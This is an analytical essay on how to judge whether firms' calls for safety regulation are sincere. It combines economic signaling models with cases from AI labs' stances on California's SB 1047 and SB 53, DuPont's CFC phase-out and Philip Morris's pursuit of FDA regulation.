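Firms differ in their influence, costs and rivals, so not every sincere firm will back a given rule, and some insincere firms will. Suppose that 80% of sincere firms and 60% of insincere firms would back it, and the rest would oppose it. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a firm back the rule should raise the probability that the firm is sincere to 80 ÷ (80 + 60), or 57%, an increase of 7 percentage points. If the firm opposes the rule, the observer should lower that probability to 20 ÷ (20 + 40), or 33%, a decrease of 17 points.

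When most firms support a rule, opposition is more informative than support because it is rarer. The reverse holds when few firms want the rule. If only 20% of sincere firms and 5% of insincere ones would back it, support raises the probability that a firm is sincere from 50% to 80%, while a refusal lowers it only to 46%. Outsiders therefore learn more from a company that asks for a law its industry opposes than from one that welcomes a popular law.

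If a law requires no more than a firm has already pledged, a sincere firm can comply at little cost. In the original example, defeating the rule would be worth 0.1 × (60 − 20) = 4 to the insincere firm, while the sincere firm would lose 5, so only the insincere firm has a reason to oppose it. Opposing such a law can therefore be stronger evidence about a firm than supporting it.

Even the insincere firm may not want to oppose the rule openly. If it lost 3 in reputation and spent 2 on lobbying by doing so, it would end up 1 worse off and would do better to keep quiet. A trade association that opposed the rule on its behalf could spare it the loss of reputation. *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that companies such as OpenAI and Meta didn't publicly oppose SB 53 but that technology lobbying groups did.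 Such groups have many members, though, so their opposition doesn't show what any one member wanted.

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Scott Wiener's California predecessor to SB 53. Wiener replied that the bill only asked large labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risks, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. If he described the bill fairly, OpenAI's opposition should count against the sincerity of its pledge more than its support would have counted in favor.

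A sincere firm may still oppose a law because it is badly drafted. In its letter against California's SB 1047, OpenAI wrote that it supported the goal of developing and deploying frontier models safely, but argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and that the federal government should set the rules instead.

The model allows for such a firm. Suppose that poor drafting reduces the safety benefit to the sincere firm from 40 to 10, and that pointless paperwork raises its compliance cost from 10 to 45. Its gain from backing the rule is then 0.1 × (10 + 20 − 45) + 3 − 2 = −0.5, so it doesn't back the rule. If such defects reduced the share of sincere firms backing the rule from 80% to 60%, sincere and insincere firms would back it equally often, and a firm's position would not be evidence of whether it is sincere.

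The worse a bill is, the less a firm's opposition to it counts against the firm. But insincere firms can also object to the drafting, since any bill has flaws. A firm that warns about lost growth isn't disputing that testing would make AI safer. A preference for federal rules is harder to interpret. A firm may sincerely want a single national standard, but Wiener said he doubted Congress would act. If a firm opposes a state bill that has a real chance of passing and calls for a federal one that almost certainly won't pass, it can improve its reputation with little risk of having to comply with new rules.

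### What a firm reveals by acting before the law requires it

Firms that want a rule sometimes follow it before it exists. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) works out what a government can learn from this.

Two firms, a leader and a rival, can make the same product with either of two technologies. The bad technology harms outsiders, for instance by polluting. The good one doesn't, but it may cost more. Its cost is either low or high, and both firms know which, but the government doesn't. Either way, the leader can use it more cheaply than its rival. The government is benevolent and weighs the harm to outsiders against the effects on consumers and profits.

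The game has two periods. In the first, no law requires the good technology, and the leader decides whether to adopt it anyway, which economists call *overcompliance*. The government sees the leader's choice and revises its estimate of the cost. At the start of the second period, the government decides whether to require both firms to use the good technology. The rival always uses the bad technology unless the law requires the good one. Because the rival would only lose from regulation, the government has no reason to believe its complaints about the cost.

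The table shows the leader's profit for one period in Denicolò's main example, with prices rescaled so that the market price is 100 minus the number of units sold. The bad technology costs nothing to use. The good technology costs the leader either 0 or 12.5 per unit, and costs the rival 25 more per unit than it costs the leader.

| | Good technology is cheap | Good technology is expensive |
|---|---|---|
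| Both firms use the bad technology | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Only the leader uses the good technology | 1,111 | 625 |
| A law makes both firms use it | 1,736 | 1,406 |

The leader gains from the law whether the technology is cheap or expensive, so the government can't take its word that the technology is cheap. Denicolò calls this the cheap-talk assumption. Adopting the technology early is more persuasive. If it is cheap, early adoption costs the leader nothing and gains it an extra 625 once the law passes. If it is expensive, the leader gives up 486 in the first period to gain 295 in the second, which isn't worth doing if the periods are equally long. The leader therefore adopts early only when the technology is cheap, and the government, knowing this, regulates when it sees early adoption.

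A call for regulation separates sincere firms from insincere ones only if several conditions hold. The leader must gain from regulation even after paying its own compliance costs. Regulation must benefit society if the technology is cheap but not if it is expensive, since otherwise the government wouldn't care which it was. The government must also be pessimistic enough about the cost that it wouldn't regulate without new evidence. When the technology is cheap, the leader must value later profits enough to accept any cost of adopting it early.

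If later profits matter too much, the signal becomes less reliable. In this example, a leader with an expensive technology starts to imitate one with a cheap technology once the second period counts for more than 1.65 times the first. Suppose it counts for twice as much, the government initially sees a 20% chance that the technology is cheap, and it will regulate only if that chance is above 50%. In one outcome, a leader with an expensive technology adopts it early a quarter of the time. Early adoption then raises the government's estimate to exactly 50%, and it regulates in about 82% of such cases. Some of those laws do more harm than good, because the technology was expensive after all. (In another outcome, nobody adopts early and the government never regulates.)

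The model ends after one law, so it leaves out the ratchet effect, which could deter a firm from acting early.

The government learns from early adoption that compliance is cheap, but not whether the leader cares about the harm, since the leader in this model wants only profit. If the government decides not to regulate, the leader goes back to the bad technology in the second period whenever the good one costs more. Such a company is insincere by any reasonable standard, yet it adopted the precaution early and wanted a law to require it. To judge whether a real company is different, outsiders can check whether it keeps the precaution after lawmakers reject the rule.

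Denicolò also explains that a bare announcement would be enough if the leader gained from regulation only when the technology was cheap. The leader would then have no reason to ask for a law when the technology was expensive, so the government could believe it. An earlier version of the paper, *A Signalling Model of Environmental Overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2000), assumes only that the leader gains when the technology is cheap. By the same logic, calls for safety rules are most credible when an insincere firm would regret getting the rule and when its support has a real chance of getting the rule passed. In the first model, an insincere firm would regret the rule if *g* was 20 and its compliance cost was 60, but not if *g* was 80.

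Denicolò's main real-world example is the oil company Arco. In 1992 California's air regulator introduced gasoline standards that people expected to raise refining costs substantially. The industry's association fought them, but Arco, its largest firm, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the regulator to base its 1996 standards on it. The industry became more concentrated after the stricter rules, which suggests that Arco may have gained from its rivals' higher costs. Arco's support was good evidence that refiners could make the cleaner fuel, but not that Arco would have kept making it at a loss.

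### Low costs from keeping a pledge, and low costs from size

A safety rule may cost a firm little because the firm already keeps its pledge. IAPP reports, for example, that Anthropic backed SB 53 as a law that would put in place standards it already followed. But a firm may also be able to afford the rule simply because it is large. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies can more easily bear.

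Firm size can matter enough to make support for a rule misleading. Suppose a large, insincere firm has a compliance cost of only 12, with the other numbers at their original values. It gains 0.1 × (20 − 12) + 3 − 2 = 1.8 by backing the rule, so it does. Suppose also that a small, sincere firm has kept its pledge but would have to spend 50 on lawyers and auditors to prove it. The rule also helps its larger rivals at its expense, so its *g* is −20. Its gain from backing the rule is 0.1 × (40 − 20 − 50) + 3 − 2 = −2, so it doesn't back it.

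A rule may add little to a firm's costs because the firm was already running the required tests, or because it is so large that the tests would take only a tiny share of its revenue. Outsiders can partly separate these explanations by looking at what the firm was spending on the tests before anyone proposed the rule. Both can be true of a large company that has been running the tests for years.

Past conduct isn't proof of sincerity either. *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection* (Grey, 2018) models a polluting firm that invests in clean technology and then lobbies for strict rules to take market share from its rivals. Such a firm may have made the investment with the lobbying in mind. *Frontrunners and Laggards* (Urpelainen) presents a related model in which companies act voluntarily to bring about regulation that keeps new competitors out, and only those with low costs do so.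 Urpelainen adds that this isn't always bad for society, because the regulator gets a better estimate of what compliance costs. A firm's early compliance can therefore help lawmakers decide whether a rule is practical, even if the firm's motives are selfish, but it is less useful for deciding whether to trust the firm without a rule.

### When a misleading campaign costs a firm its reputation

In *Structural Power and Public Policy*, Bernhagen and Bräuninger model lobbying with a penalty for misleading officials. The firms in their model lobby against policies rather than for them, but the policymaker faces a similar problem because a firm has private information and a motive to misrepresent it.

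In the model, a planned policy would harm a business either severely or slightly, and only the business knows which. It can campaign against the policy, at a cost, or stay silent. The policymaker then passes the policy or drops it. Passing a severely harmful policy would damage the economy and reduce her chances of reelection, but dropping the policy would break a promise to voters, however harmful it is. If she passes the policy and finds that the business misled her, the business is penalized, for example by losing access to her in future.

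Suppose a policy would cost a business 50 if the harm is severe and 5 if it is minor, and a campaign costs 10. If the policymaker will drop the policy when a business campaigns, a severely affected business campaigns because it would rather lose 10 than 50. A slightly affected one stays silent because it would rather lose 5 than 10. The policymaker can therefore believe any business that campaigns. More generally, the campaign must cost more than the minor harm but less than the severe harm and the penalty combined. If a campaign cost only 3, a slightly affected business would want to run one too.

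The penalty for exaggerating a policy's damage matters more when the policymaker is likely to adopt the policy despite opposition. If that happens, a business that exaggerated has paid for a failed campaign and loses credibility when the damage turns out to be small.

Bernhagen and Bräuninger illustrate the model with two cases. Around 2000, British investigators found that four banks held almost 90% of the small-business banking market in England and Wales and were making excess profits of $525 million a year. The government publicly committed to fixing this. The banks warned that the proposed measures could hurt small businesses, but the Competition Commission had examined their profits and could contradict them. The banks also had a long relationship of trust with the Treasury to protect, and they did little more than complain. A senior HSBC manager estimated that the bank spent under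 $20,000 on lobbying over eighteen months. In 2002 the banks accepted the rules.

The plastics industry had more success in the German state of Hesse. In 1992 the state government decided to phase PVC out of social housing. Bernhagen and Bräuninger put the extra cost at about 2% per home. The industry feared that other states would follow and predicted up to 10,000 job losses. On 14 June 1993, 6,000 workers demonstrated outside the state parliament. Unemployment was rising, and the government couldn't risk the industry being right, so it backed down. The campaign was expensive, but the industry would have run it whether the harm was severe or minor, so the expense didn't make its claims more credible.

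These cases fit the model, but Bernhagen and Bräuninger chose them because their circumstances matched particular outcomes in it, so they illustrate the model more than they test it. The banking case also depended on the government having its own source of information, which the model leaves out.

A penalty for misleading people can make support for a rule informative even when the firm has almost no influence over whether the rule passes. In the first model, with *p* at 0.01 and *R* at 3, the insincere firm gained 0.6 by backing the rule. If it also runs a 10% risk of being exposed and losing 10, its expected gain falls by 1, to −0.4, and it doesn't back the rule. The sincere firm has nothing to expose and still gains 1.5. The range of *k* that separates the two firms is now wider by 1, and that added width remains even when *p* is zero.

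Insincere support for a rule is hard to expose. The Competition Commission could compare the banks' warnings with their accounts, but a firm's intentions don't appear in its accounts. If the rule passes and the state enforces it, an insincere firm complies like everyone else. If the rule fails, the firm reveals its insincerity only when it breaks its pledge, which may take years. Greenpeace learned what McCoy thought of Exxon's carbon tax position only by secretly recording him.

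## Which features of a lobbying position make it more telling?

Outsiders rarely have a secret recording to go on, so they have to judge a firm's call for regulation by its visible features. The features that matter include how much the call would hurt an insincere firm, when the harm would come, and whether the firm could avoid it by keeping its word.

### Four kinds of cost

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023) describes four kinds of costly signal in AI. They wrote it for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. The classification comes from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), a paper on how states make threats believable. The examples in this table are CSET's.

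| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs: building facilities to test AI models | Reducible costs: investing in models that are easier to interpret |
| Paid later | Installment costs: verifying AI systems over a long period | Tying hands: publicly committing to test models |

A firm *ties its hands* by doing something that will hurt it if it backs out. If it makes a promise in public, breaking the promise will embarrass it, while keeping the promise adds no further burden. *Sunk costs* are gone whatever the firm does next. *Installment costs* fall due later, but also regardless of what the firm does. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance an installment cost. The firm could stop paying some installments, so something else has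 to back up its promise to pay them. The firm pays *reducible costs* at the start but can recover some of the money by keeping its word. A state that threatens war and builds bomb shelters will get some benefit from the shelters if it fights. A company that buys equipment to make safety tests cheaper gets its money back only if it keeps testing.

A call for legislation binds a firm only if the law passes. If it fails, the firm is as free as before, apart from any embarrassment over changing its mind. CSET counts licensing requirements as a sunk cost, but a firm that merely asks for one has so far spent only its lobbying budget. In the earlier model, the insincere firm's support raised the chance of passage so little that it added only 6 to the firm's expected costs, compared with a compliance cost of 60 if the rule passed.

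Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds of cost in online experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read about a country that threatened war over territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to its threat, where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a cost of 10 made the threat more convincing than no cost did, but a cost of 2 did not. Only reducible costs made the threat more convincing even when they were low. The experiments measured beliefs about imaginary countries. People may judge companies differently, and their judgments may not be justified.

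### Anthropic's delayed release of Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after Anthropic decided to hold Claude back, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile in TIME. *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET report, classes the revenue Anthropic lost as an installment cost and concludes that accepting it made the company's safety commitments more credible. The report interprets the delay as an attempt to encourage responsible norms in the industry, not to win a larger market share later.

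What a sacrifice reveals about a firm depends on the cost the firm expected, and Anthropic may have expected the delay to cost much less than it did. Nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular chatbots would become. Perrigo put the likely cost of the delay in the billions of dollars. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2026 that the company had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI", NDTV reported.

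The main objection is that hardly anyone could see the signal. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained the decision to delay in two sentences of a very long document, months after ChatGPT came out. Restraint that rival companies didn't know about could hardly have reassured them. But the lack of publicity makes the delay better evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a firm has less reputation to gain from a quiet sacrifice. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that not all signals are intentional. According to Perrigo, the delay later made Amodei more credible to many people concerned with AI safety.

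Other critics doubt that holding a model back is a sacrifice. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describes a routine of "scare, hype, release", in which warnings about a model publicize it. His description fits a heavily publicized delay better than it fits the one in 2022.

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report appeared. According to Fortune (2024), she later said that the report's more favorable treatment of Anthropic had enraged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If so, at least one AI company cared a good deal about how outsiders read such signals.

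### When an insincere actor can afford the signal

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more pessimistic about costly signals. Their paper is about states, specifically how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties. The *power shift* problem is that a state's conduct while others can constrain it is weak evidence of what it would do once they can't. The *type shift* problem is that the people in charge may be replaced or may come to want different things.

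One argument is that sunk and installment costs are poor signals of restraint because an aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one. The aggressive state would accept the same costs, wait until it was strong enough and then attack.

Firms can face a version of this problem. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to any firm, perhaps because officials inspect it less, and that an insincere firm can gain another 20 by breaking its pledge later. If each firm spends 8 to look trustworthy, the sincere one ends up with 2 and the insincere one with 22. The insincere firm would be willing to spend any sum that the sincere one would.

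The earlier model left this out by giving both firms the same reputational benefit of 3. If being trusted were worth 10 to the insincere firm and still 3 to the sincere one, the range of lobbying costs at which only the sincere firm lobbies would shrink from 9 to 2.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could, by contrast, post a deposit, placing assets in escrow with a third party and losing them if it broke its commitment. In the example of the two firms, a deposit of 25 would leave the insincere firm with 10 if it kept its pledge and 5 if it broke it, so it would keep the pledge. Both kinds of firm would be willing to post the deposit, so observers would learn that the pledge was likely to hold, but not which firm was sincere. If breaking the pledge came to be worth 200 instead of 20, the insincere firm would break it and forfeit the 25.

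A state with overwhelming power might also take its deposit back by force. Firms usually can't, because they operate under governments that can fine them, so a law can bind a firm more securely than a promise can bind a state. But SB 53's maximum civil penalty of $1 million would hardly deter a company that expected to make billions by breaking the law.

Patell and Guest allow that signaling may still work. An adversary that is unsure whether it faces a threat may need only modest reassurance, and several weak measures together may provide it. Observers of firms can likewise combine several imperfect pieces of evidence.

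### Six tests

Each of the following tests gives a rough estimate of something in the earlier model.

| Test | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the rule cost the firm more, relative to its rivals, than inaction would? | *g* and *c*, the commercial gain and the compliance cost |
| 2. Is the request specific enough to enact and enforce? | Whether the firm would ever have to pay *c* |
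| 3. Does the firm's support matter to the outcome? | The size of *p*, its influence on whether the rule passes |
| 4. Do its private drafts, trade associations and political donations match its public position? | Whether *p* is positive or negative |
| 5. Does it already do what it asks others to do? | How far *c* differs between sincere and insincere firms |
| 6. Did its position come before, or survive, a change in its interests? | How much of its support depends on *g* and *R* |

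**Cost relative to rivals.** Outsiders can judge only indirectly whether an insincere firm would regret getting a rule, by looking at which companies a bill covers, which of them would have to change most, and whether compliance costs grow with sales. They also need to know what would happen without the bill. In the earlier example of federal preemption, an observer who looked only at what the federal law cost the firm would have wrongly concluded that the firm was making a sacrifice, when it benefited overall.

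The answer can also depend on which rivals the firm is compared with. Critics have called Anthropic's proposals a bid for regulatory capture, and Amodei has denied that they would help large companies much. When Perrigo profiled Anthropic, it was smaller than the other leading developers but had raised more than $7 billion. The same rule could therefore have hurt it relative to Google and helped it relative to a new start-up.

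**Specificity.** A lobbying position is more telling when it includes the details legislators need to write a rule: which firms it covers, what they must do and by when, who will check, and what the penalty is. A firm that leaves all of this out and asks only for "sensible regulation" hasn't accepted any particular burden. The penalty matters especially because a fine that is too small may not change what firms do, as in the earlier example of a race between two companies.

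However, precise requests aren't always demanding. A detailed bill can require almost nothing, or set requirements that the firm's own product already meets. And a sincere firm may make vague requests because the technology is new and nobody yet knows which precautions work.

**Influence.** An endorsement is more telling when it substantially changes a bill's chance of passing. Raising that chance from 95% to 96% is about as uninformative as raising it from 0% to 1%. Observers should judge the chance as of when the firm took its position, since a bill that passed easily may have seemed likely to fail a month earlier. Influence alone doesn't show whether a firm is sincere, because a sincere firm may be too small to affect any bill, and an insincere firm that expects to profit from a rule will use its influence too.

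**Private conduct.** Suppose a firm's public support for a rule raises its chance of passing by two percentage points, while a trade association the firm funds lowers it by five, so *p* is −0.03. With the other numbers in the original model unchanged, the insincere firm gains −0.03 × (0 + 20 − 60) + 3 − 2 = 2.2. It would have lost 3 by supporting the rule wholeheartedly. The sincere firm would lose 0.5 by supporting the rule publicly while funding the association, because it wants the rule to pass.

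If a firm privately drafts changes that remove the penalties it has praised in public, that is strong evidence that its pledges are insincere. Most of the available evidence is weaker. Trade associations represent many members, so their positions may not match any one firm's. Companies donate to politicians for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, and a firm may ask for changes in private because a bill contains mistakes. A firm may also have a clean record only because its emails never became public.

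**Existing practice.** A firm that takes a precaution before the law requires it has paid sunk or installment costs that a firm with no intention of keeping its pledge might have avoided. But Denicolò's model shows that a firm that cares only about profit may also adopt a precaution early to get its rivals regulated.

A firm that lobbies for a precaution it hasn't taken may still be sincere. If it is in a race, it may want a rule precisely because acting alone would put it too far behind. Outsiders should therefore consider how much acting alone would hurt the firm. If a firm asks for a law requiring companies to publish their test results, and could publish its own tomorrow at little expense, its failure to do so is strong evidence that it isn't sincere. If it asks for a law requiring everyone to delay new products by a year, its failure to delay its own is much weaker evidence.

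If a firm keeps backing a rule after the market changes so that the rule would help its rivals at its expense, that is better evidence of sincerity than its original support. In the earlier model, both kinds of firm backed the rule when *g* was 80. If *g* then falls to −20, the sincere firm still gains 0.1 × (40 − 20 − 10) + 3 − 2 = 2 by backing the rule, while the insincere one would lose 7.

A firm may also stand by a position because dropping it would be embarrassing, or change it for good reasons, such as having learned something from an accident. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to stop training models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards. Futurism reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A sincere firm that couldn't sustain its pledge alone might say that,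 but so might a firm that merely found the pledge inconvenient.

### Scoring two invented firms

Northway and Calder make batteries for electric bicycles. Both have pledged to test every new design for fire risk. Northway says it welcomes sensible national standards. Calder asks legislators to pass a specific bill, which would require an outside laboratory to test each design and would fine violators 5% of their sales. The bill is two votes short of a majority.

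An observer can score the firms by estimating likelihood ratios for the tests. The first three tests share one ratio, because a costly rule puts an insincere firm at risk only if the rule can pass and the state can enforce it. All the figures are invented, and the percentages in the table show the share of sincere firms, then of insincere firms, that would act in the same way.

| Tests | Northway | Ratio | Calder | Ratio |
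|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Names no bill (80%, 80%) | 1 | Backs an enforceable bill in a close vote, though it would cost Calder more than its larger rivals (30%, 10%) | 3 |
| 4 | Sits on the board of a trade association that is fighting the bill (20%, 50%) | 0.4 | Asks for the same bill in private emails (90%, 60%) | 1.5 |
| 5 | Tests its designs itself and publishes nothing (50%, 50%) | 1 | Was already paying an outside laboratory before anyone proposed the bill (60%, 30%) | 2 |
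| 6 | First called for standards after one of its batteries caught fire (40%, 50%) | 0.8 | Its interests haven't changed since it took its position | 1 |
| All six | | 0.32 | | 9 |

An observer who started at even odds would now think Northway 24% likely to be sincere and Calder 90% likely. Northway's vague statement did not by itself lower its probability. Without its seat on the trade association's board, Northway's probability would be 44%.

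Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose a journalist discovers that Calder owns the patent on the required test, so its rivals would have to pay it a fee for every design. An insincere firm in Calder's position would then also back the bill in public, ask for it in private and use the test early to promote it, so the ratios of 3, 1.5 and 2 all fall to about 1. The probability that Calder is sincere returns to roughly 50%.

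## What happened when industry leaders pushed for mandatory standards?

Calder, the invented battery maker, looked much less trustworthy once a journalist found that it owned the patent on the test it wanted the law to require. SawStop, a real American table-saw company, likewise held patents on the kind of safety device it asked the government to make compulsory. Three much larger companies, the chemical producer DuPont, the cigarette maker Philip Morris and the toy company Mattel, have also backed binding rules for their own industries. All four campaigns began long enough ago that we can compare what the companies promised with what they did later.

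### DuPont and the ozone layer

CFCs were cheap, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In newspaper advertisements and testimony to Congress, DuPont, the world's largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone (Smith, 1998, *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy*).

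The promise left DuPont to decide what counted as reputable evidence. Meanwhile the company urged Congress to delay regulation for two or three years until the science was clearer, as Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's Money in the Air*. The United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978 anyway, which cost DuPont about a third of its CFC business. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to fight them.

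New studies in the early 1980s lowered the expected ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. DuPont, which had been spending $3 million to $4 million a year on developing CFC substitutes, then stopped funding the work. Richard Heckert, who later chaired the company, said the substitutes could never compete with CFCs because they cost more. A company that expected to have to keep its promise might have kept looking for alternatives, although the new evidence suggested it might never have to.

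In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise further, and in September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits.

The freeze that DuPont proposed in 1986 was modest. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up, and when the agency later pushed to end production within ten years, DuPont preferred 20 to 30. One of the company's scientists and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol, the September 1987 treaty that required countries to halve production by 2000.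 According to Maxwell and Briscoe, it preferred this compromise to a faster phase-out under American law. Its support looks like an attempt to forestall stricter rules, although the treaty went well beyond the freeze DuPont had proposed.

Companies that bought CFCs would bear most of the cost, since DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. They could afford it because CFCs made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. Small CFC producers, especially in developing countries, stood to lose their business because they lacked the technology to make anything else. DuPont had little to lose. CFCs brought in about 2% of its sales, and margins were thin because the aerosol ban had left the industry with too many factories. The substitutes could earn better margins, but customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs.

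Scholars disagree about how much DuPont's lead in substitutes explains its change of position. Grey, who uses DuPont as a leading example in his model of lobbying for market share, suggests that the company had already invested in cleaner chemicals and stood to win customers from its European rivals. He quotes a DuPont director, Joseph Glass, who saw "tremendous market potential" in the regulation of a $3 billion market. Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's progress on substitutes as limited. They give more weight to the opportunity all large producers had to replace a cheap commodity with more profitable specialty chemicals, and they think the European companies eventually accepted limits for the same reason.

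Smith reports that until 1988, DuPont's research spending on substitutes was less than half the company's average, relative to sales. A company counting on a technical lead would probably have spent heavily to extend it, so this fits Maxwell and Briscoe's account better. It also sets DuPont apart from Arco, which already had its cleaner gasoline when it asked for a rule. But on either account, DuPont had enough reason to do what it did even if it cared only about profit.

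Grey dates the reversal to March 1988, eighteen months later than Maxwell and Briscoe do, but DuPont made two decisions. In 1986 it accepted limits on production, and in 1988 it agreed to stop it altogether, as it had promised in the 1970s. The second decision came rather late, since aircraft measurements had already provided strong evidence in 1987 that chlorine was destroying ozone over Antarctica. Yet when senators asked DuPont in February 1988 to stop making CFCs, it answered that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of scientists, one of them from DuPont, reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later the company announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

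A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences that week. That may well be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that management had realized two years earlier that the company's future lay in substitutes, so there was less left to discuss. One vice president warned colleagues that other producers would withdraw first if DuPont didn't, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit. The company therefore acted on its old promise when doing so was cheap and probably profitable, as a firm would have done whether or not it was sincere.

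DuPont kept making CFCs in shrinking quantities into the mid-1990s, and said that its customers and the US government still needed them. It also invested more than $500 million in alternatives and in 1991 urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out.

DuPont's position on HCFCs is harder to judge. These substitutes damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do, and DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40% of future demand with them. When environmental groups proposed banning many of them, DuPont told Congress that other technologies weren't ready and that without HCFCs many users would keep using CFCs for longer. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in 1990, and by 1991 DuPont had accepted regulation of the most harmful ones. DuPont's argument about safety was reasonable, but it was also much like the one it had made for CFCs in the 1970s, when it called restrictions impractical.

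### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In 1994 the heads of the large American tobacco companies swore before Congress that cigarettes were not addictive. Lawsuits and public anger then led Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, to promise better behavior. In 1997 it told a Senate committee that, except in litigation, it would stop publicly disputing whether smoking was addictive, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. The next year it set up a department to discourage young people from smoking. Concern about regulation led to both that work and the company's later help for smokers who wanted to quit, according to McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017) in *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*. These promises covered what Philip Morris would say and whom it would sell to, but did not commit it to making cigarettes less deadly.

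The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over tobacco in 1996. Philip Morris and other cigarette makers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favor in March 2000. Philip Morris had already changed its policy by then, saying in February that it was open to some regulation, as Barker (2009) notes in *Thank You for Regulating*. It spent much of the next decade lobbying Congress to give the FDA authority over tobacco.

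Litigation forced Philip Morris to release its internal documents, so outsiders know more than usual about why it sought regulation. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, analyzed about 3,000 of these documents and concluded that the company mainly wanted to repair its public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. In a poll the company commissioned in March 2001, the share of adults with an unfavorable view of it fell from 50% to 35% when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. In the earlier model's terms, Philip Morris had measured *R*, its reputational benefit, and found it to be large.

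The company also used twelve focus groups to test explanations for its new position. The participants found business reasons, such as a more predictable market, more believable than moral ones. Philip Morris then made stability and predictability part of its core message, along with ensuring that only informed adults chose to smoke. Its admission of a selfish motive was therefore a product of market research, although such admissions can make a firm seem unusually candid.

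Philip Morris executives told the board that some regulation was inevitable and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic one. The company's law firm drafted model legislation, and its public relations firm appears to have prepared materials to help a congressman promote his bill. Meanwhile, Philip Morris told the press that it did not back that bill. Speaking of rival tobacco companies, one of its lawyers told a member of Congress that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because then the bill would not look like a favor to the industry.

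The law that Congress finally passed in 2009 was stricter than the one Philip Morris had wanted eight years earlier.

| What Philip Morris wanted around 2001 | What the 2009 Act provided |
|---|---|
| Keep a clause in a 1965 law that blocks some lawsuits and state rules | Kept the clause, but gave states more power over cigarette advertising |
| No FDA power to eliminate nicotine | The FDA may not require nicotine levels of zero |
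| Text-only warnings on 25% of the pack | Warnings with pictures on half of the front and back |
| Freedom to call cigarettes "light" | A ban on the term unless the FDA approves it |
| Approval of reduced-risk products that help individual smokers | Approval only if the product also benefits the health of the whole population |

Philip Morris kept most of what it had treated as essential. Its chief lobbyist had once told congressional staff that the company would "do everything in our power to kill" any bill that repealed the 1965 clause. It conceded the other three points. The company may have changed its mind, and the internal documents aren't enough to tell, because most of them date from 2000 and 2001. But it also had a strong commercial reason to accept the stricter terms.

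Philip Morris sold 50.4% of the cigarettes in the United States at the end of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, had about 28% of the market, Investor's Business Daily reported. Smaller brands grow mainly by persuading smokers to switch, which is difficult without advertising, and the law restricted both advertising and new products. Oneindia (2007) reported that some people called an earlier version of the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". A Reynolds spokesman told Convenience Store News that the final version was the most anticompetitive bill Congress had passed in decades.

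Barker has some doubts about the rivals' complaint. The 1998 settlement with the states had already closed off most cigarette advertising, and less advertising would probably shrink the whole market, including Philip Morris's part of it. He concludes that the split in the industry is a mystery. It is less mysterious given that a small gain in market share would have been enough to offset the lost sales. A company with half the market that expects total sales to fall by 5% breaks even if its share rises to 52.6%. Such a company might reasonably have hoped for more than that if its rivals could no longer use advertising to regain share.

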